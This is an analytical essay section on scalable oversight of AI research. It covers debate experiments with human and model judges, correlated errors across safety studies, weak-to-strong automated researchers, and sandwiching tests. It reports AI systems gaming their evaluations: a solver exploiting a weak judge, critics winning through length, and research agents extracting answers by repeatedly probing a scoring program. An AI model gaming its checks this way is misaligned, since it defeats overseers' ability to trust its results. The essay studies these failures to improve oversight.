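Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the judges had improved. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Across its experiments, 507 people chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again.

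| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the model arguing opposite sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One copy arguing for one answer, which could be wrong | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several people's answers combined by weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be chance, but it is less impressive than it looks because guessing would be right half the time. A debate that only made people doubt their first answer would have raised accuracy from 41.3% towards 50%. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in the second row could easily be chance. The voting result is the most encouraging because it is well above 50%.

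Language models made less reliable judges. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Panels of models did no better, even with more members. When panels of similar models discussed their answers, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

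*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second criticizes or endorses it, and a weaker model acts as judge and decides whether it is correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost no benefit.

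A developer also needs to know what happens when models train on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model as a judge that could not see the correct answers. In ordinary training, the judge's rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning what the judge would accept. In debate training, the model also learned to criticize solutions, and the critic received a reward of 1 − r when the judge gave the solver r.

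The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the model trained on the real answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice because, without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

In early trials of debate, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and persuaded the judge almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which they admit is too short for some good arguments. They could tell that the long criticisms were winning unfairly because they could check the solutions to the mathematics problems. If the same thing happened with research plans, which can't be checked this way, a developer might conclude that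 the plans were bad.

There are few results on questions without clear answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. That would help an overseer if the models' beliefs were usually right, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were. The judge was another language model, and its opinions significantly affected the verdicts.

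Leike reports that Anthropic's work on scalable oversight focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. His team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank the protocols for open-ended work. The recent experiments make debate more promising than that assessment suggests for tasks with checkable answers, but Elasky and colleagues say they haven't shown it works on fuzzier ones.

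### Ten reassuring studies

Even if people could judge each study correctly, they would still have to combine the studies. Suppose ten studies all suggest that the next model is safe. If the model were dangerous, each study would have a 30% chance of wrongly reassuring everyone. If the studies are independent, the chance of all ten being wrong together is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. But suppose they all assume that a model treats the mistakes people can detect in the same way as the mistakes they can't. If the model is dangerous, there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and then every study will be reassuring whatever the truth. The chance of all ten being wrong together is now at least 10%, roughly 17,000 times as high, although each study taken alone is exactly as reliable as before.

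The next table shows what a developer should believe after a number of reassuring studies if she initially thought there was a 20% chance the model was dangerous. It assumes that a safe model always produces a reassuring result.

| Reassuring studies | Chance of danger if the studies are independent | Chance of danger if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
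| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Ten studies that share the assumption provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones, and another ninety would add almost nothing. Investigating the assumption would help the developer much more. If she could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 2%, the chance of danger would fall from 2.4% to 0.5%.

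Discounting AI research by volume protects a reader only if the discount reflects what the studies have in common. A cautious reader might count a hundred machine-written studies as only ten, but if he then treated those ten as independent, he would still put the chance of danger at less than one in 600,000.

Judges can also share mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that in panels made up of copies of one language model, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. By the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, ten judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and ten with a correlation of 0.95 to about 1.05. Errors were still correlated when panels mixed models from different families.

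In a real assessment, nobody would know these numbers. Some shared assumptions are obvious, as when two studies use the same technique, but others are not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

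One commenter compared this with the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had estimated how likely different loans were to fail together, but they used data from years when house prices had only risen. Better arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the choice of data.

Debate in its usual form doesn't solve this problem because it treats a claim as a chain of deductive steps, where one false step defeats the claim, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence. Engineers who write formal safety arguments sometimes use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which, and Bowkis and colleagues think similar techniques might help here. They also suggest having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain what was learned from it. People could check these studies more easily, but they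 would have to trust the system not to leave out anything important.

### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train a system on tasks they can check and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, they might want a system that designs experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably score such designs, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and score those predictions.

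Suppose two systems both predict 90% of the results correctly, one because it has learned what makes models lie and the other because it has learned which kinds of test models usually pass. Developers would want the first to design their experiments, but they can't identify it from the scores. They would have to judge the designs themselves, and they chose the easier task of prediction because they couldn't judge designs well. The remaining option is to use a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which skills carry over, but nobody has one yet.

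People can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on it directly. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues don't accept models' success at ordinary writing as evidence that such skills carry over without direct training.

Research with a clear score looks very different. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. It is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score was

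performance gap recovered = (result − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and a new method reaches 65%, the method scores 0.25.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

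The agents also found ways to cheat that nobody on the team had predicted. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. They could also submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so they changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

But the researchers could detect the cheating and test the agents' ideas on new data. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are disappointing next to 0.97, but developers lack this kind of information on a fuzzy task.

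Anthropic reported stronger results in August 2026. Its automated researchers looked for ways to reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. It also did well in a separate audit that tested the model over longer conversations.

This is good evidence for Leike's view that AI systems can do useful alignment research before anyone solves the hard fuzzy tasks. People still had to choose the ten failures and decide how to measure them. frmsaul thinks researchers should delegate as many such measurable tasks as possible, but says some problems are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The two experts couldn't settle a very similar question about the chess experiment.

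### Advantages that creativity researchers had

The methods for judging poems, music and paintings usually had three advantages that people supervising AI research may lack. The judges were at least as able as the maker, nobody trained the maker to get high scores, and a wrong verdict did little harm.

The first advantage, which the Consensual Assessment Technique depends on, is disappearing slowly. In January 2026, Leike wrote that researchers could still read and understand what their models were doing. Checking the agents' ideas took Wen and colleagues far less time than coming up with them would have, although they found some of the ideas alien. So a skilled person with enough time can usually still judge the work. Lack of time is the greater difficulty at present, because nine agents can do 800 hours of research in five days. Developers can hand the checking to AI reviewers, but Redwood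 Research describes such reviewers sometimes accepting a misleading summary even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for.

The second advantage has largely gone, because developers now routinely train language models on their judges' scores. Most poetry generators received no feedback from their judges, although creativity research had some exceptions, such as Jordanous's music program GAmprovising, which evolved in response to listeners' ratings. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed how quickly training on a judge's scores can make the judge unreliable. Debate slowed this decline but did not make the judge more capable.

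Errors in most individual studies still do little harm. If a researcher wrongly concludes that training on chess makes a model more honest, other people can repeat the experiment, and the main loss is time. Errors become serious when a developer relies on many such conclusions to release a system or to let it supervise the next one. Current models are weak enough that people have usually been able to notice bad behaviour and correct it. People could lose that ability without any warning in the research, since a wrong safety assessment would look just like a right one.

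### Tests in which someone else has the answer

Researchers can test oversight methods without waiting for AI systems that nobody understands. They can choose tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, then see whether a method closes the gap. This is known as sandwiching, because the non-experts' ability is below the model's and the experts' ability is above it, at least on the task in question. A test might go as follows:

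1. Biologists agree on how much each of 50 experiments shows about a disease.
2. History students judge the same experiments without help.
3. Other history students judge them after reading a debate between two AI systems.
4. The researchers compare both groups' answers with those of the biologists.

If the students are right 50% of the time alone and 65% of the time with the debate, and the biologists would be right 90% of the time, the debate has closed 15 of the 40 percentage points between the students and the biologists. Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their questions had factual answers. A test of fuzzy judgement would need questions about what the evidence means.

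Finished research can also supply the answers. Researchers could take a project that ended after an AI system's training data was collected, and give the system and its overseers the project's notes up to just before the decisive experiment. The overseers would predict the outcome, and the real result would show who was right. The 43 research ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out would suit this test for systems that have never seen the results. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing systems on sets of related events, to see whether the systems allow for shared causes. In another test they propose, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help.

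Each source of answers has a weakness. The experts may share a mistake, and then a method that helped the students reach the right answer would seem to fail. Published projects are more likely to have worked, so it would be better to include abandoned ones too. Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a system makes after training against its reviewers.

It is hardest to establish whether a method that helps students match biologists would also help biologists judge work that no person understands. Researchers can look for a trend by gradually widening the gap between judge and maker. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that did this with four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a given gap, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in all four games the overseer's chance of success fell as the supervised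 system became stronger.
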